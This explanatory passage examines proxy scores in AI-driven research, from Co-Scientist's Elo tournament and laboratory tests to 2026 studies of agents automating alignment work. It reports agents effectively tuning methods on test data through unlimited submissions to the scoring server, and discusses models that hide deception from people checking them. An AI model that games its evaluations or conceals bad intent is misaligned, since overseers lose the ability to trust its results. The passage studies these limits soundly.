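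All five "real" evaluators were simulations or numerical models, so the experiment shows that a proxy can predict the result of a calculation that takes more compute. Predicting how physical batteries behave may be harder, because the proxy and the "real" evaluator can both be wrong in the same way.

Janus also saves more money than time, because every parent has to pass a real test before the search can build on it. Fifteen successive improvements therefore still need at least 15 real tests in a row. A search that built several generations on proxy scores alone would be faster, but it would risk repeating the failure with the fluorescent protein.

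### Model judges and laboratory results

Some proposals have no simulator at all, so a language model has to judge them. In Co-Scientist, some agents write hypotheses and others criticise, compare and revise them. Comparisons take place in a tournament, and each hypothesis receives an Elo rating, the system that chess uses to rank players. Under the usual formula, the probability that A beats B is

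1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. The tournament thus produces a graded score for ideas that no program can test, but the score measures only what the judge prefers.

Gottweis and colleagues first checked whether the ratings improved with more computation. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. Since a model assigned the ratings, this shows only that later hypotheses were better by the model's standards.

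They then asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random rankings would average 2.5, and with one ranking per goal, chance would typically move the average by about 0.34. This is very weak evidence that experts preferred Co-Scientist, and Gottweis and colleagues agree that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

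The strongest check came from the laboratory:

| What the researchers tested | Tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs against leukaemia cells, chosen with expert guidance | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis, in lab-grown liver tissue | 3 | 2 |

Six successes out of 11 is encouraging, but it does not show how well the tournament ranks ideas, because experts chose which of the highly ranked candidates to test. For the first group, they picked five drugs from a list of 30. To validate the ranking, researchers would also need to test some low-ranked candidates, without knowing which candidates had ranked high or low. Gottweis and colleagues say that large-scale laboratory validation is infeasible because of the time and resources it would take. The difficulty of laboratory testing is also why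 people need a judge such as the tournament.

A successful laboratory test is only a proxy for helping patients. KIRA6, the one success in the second group, halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a non-leukaemia line. But it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar to do the same to two of the four leukaemia lines, so the drug was less effective against them than against the non-leukaemia cells.

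Binimetinib, from the first group, inhibited three of the four leukaemia lines at very low concentrations. But an earlier clinical trial found that the drug alone had limited benefit in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease, and only another trial can establish whether that works. Nature Asia reports that treatments proposed by Robin, a similar system, also still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

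When some real results are available, a program may judge candidates better than a language model asked directly for its opinion. In the *Janus* experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave a language model up to 50 past results and asked it to score each new candidate. This method did worse than Janus on all five problems over the course of the search and used about eight times as many tokens per real test.

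### What AI research can score automatically

AI research includes some of the easiest problems to score and some of the hardest.

| Part of AI research | Available score | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Making a piece of code faster | Running time | Very little |
| Improving a small training run | Loss on held-out text | Proof that the gain holds for larger models |
| Improving a full-scale training run | Loss on held-out text | A cheap and prompt test |
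| Reducing a known kind of misbehaviour | Benchmarks and simulated conversations | Proof that the gain holds in real use |
| Establishing that a model is safe | None that everyone accepts | Agreement, and tests for unknown failures |
| Choosing a research direction | None that everyone accepts | A way to know its value in advance |

Running time is a nearly ideal score for code, but a large speedup in one component may make little difference overall. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's code, Google could measure both that speedup and the much smaller reduction in training time, so it did not have to guess how one would affect the other.

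Held-out loss is just as objective, but measuring it at full scale is far more expensive. Cheng and colleagues say that training across thousands of chips is too expensive an evaluation for evolutionary search. If one full-scale run takes three months, 15 successive runs take almost four years. Researchers therefore test most ideas on small models and hope that the gains will carry over to larger ones. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether they do, using agents that optimised small models for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

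### Whether gains from small experiments transferred

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model, the "student", using only the judgments of a weaker one, the "teacher". The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

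(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the server that scored them, so they had effectively selected their methods on the test data. Testing the methods on new kinds of task was a better check. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics, but on code it made the student worse than its teacher.

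The gain disappeared when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method relied on the student's own preferences between pairs of answers, and on the production data these were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the preferences badly, so a better attempt might have worked. They conclude more broadly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

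In August, Chen and colleagues used several tests at once to make such narrow solutions less likely. For each of their ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks. The evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0.

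These gains transferred much better. The methods held up on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations used as a further test. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so a broad evaluator seems to have been important to the success. However, the models were still small, and the step up in size was modest compared with the step to Claude Sonnet 4.

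Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The search had optimised this same measure, which covers only the ten chosen behaviours, so the small gap does not mean that the two models were almost equally safe. The researchers also did not test whether the gains in any of their experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

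Fast tests made these searches possible. In the main experiment, the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour within 48 hours. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took a week, five agents working in parallel would need at least 30 weeks to try that many methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to forecast which experiments will succeed, and these forecasts would be another proxy evaluator.

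### Safety and the choice of direction

A benchmark can cover only failures that someone has thought of. Even a known failure is hard to score if it is rare. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000, researchers need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Testing 150 methods this way would take 45 million conversations, and most methods would still be impossible to rank because their failure counts would differ by only one or two.

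*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that agents could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that nobody detects, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. It is difficult to decide what a good result on a proxy implies about a model's real behaviour, and to combine pieces of evidence that are not independent. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they share a blind spot. The test scores may look the same either way, so someone has to understand how the tests work to know which estimate to believe.

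The paper adds that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. These models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. A method that works on them may fail on a stronger model that does neither, and the people checking it may be unable to tell that it failed.

Anthropic expects that agents may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, by trying a very large number of ideas. If so, alignment research would be short of good evaluations rather than good ideas. The two studies give mixed evidence about how much human direction the agents need. In the April study, the agents did much better when people gave each of them a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas. In the August study, starting from researchers'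 specific ideas made no difference.

Both studies could measure the value of a direction because the problem and the way to score it were already fixed. Neither tested whether agents could decide which alignment problem most needed solving. Anthropic's researchers had made that decision, and in April they deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success.
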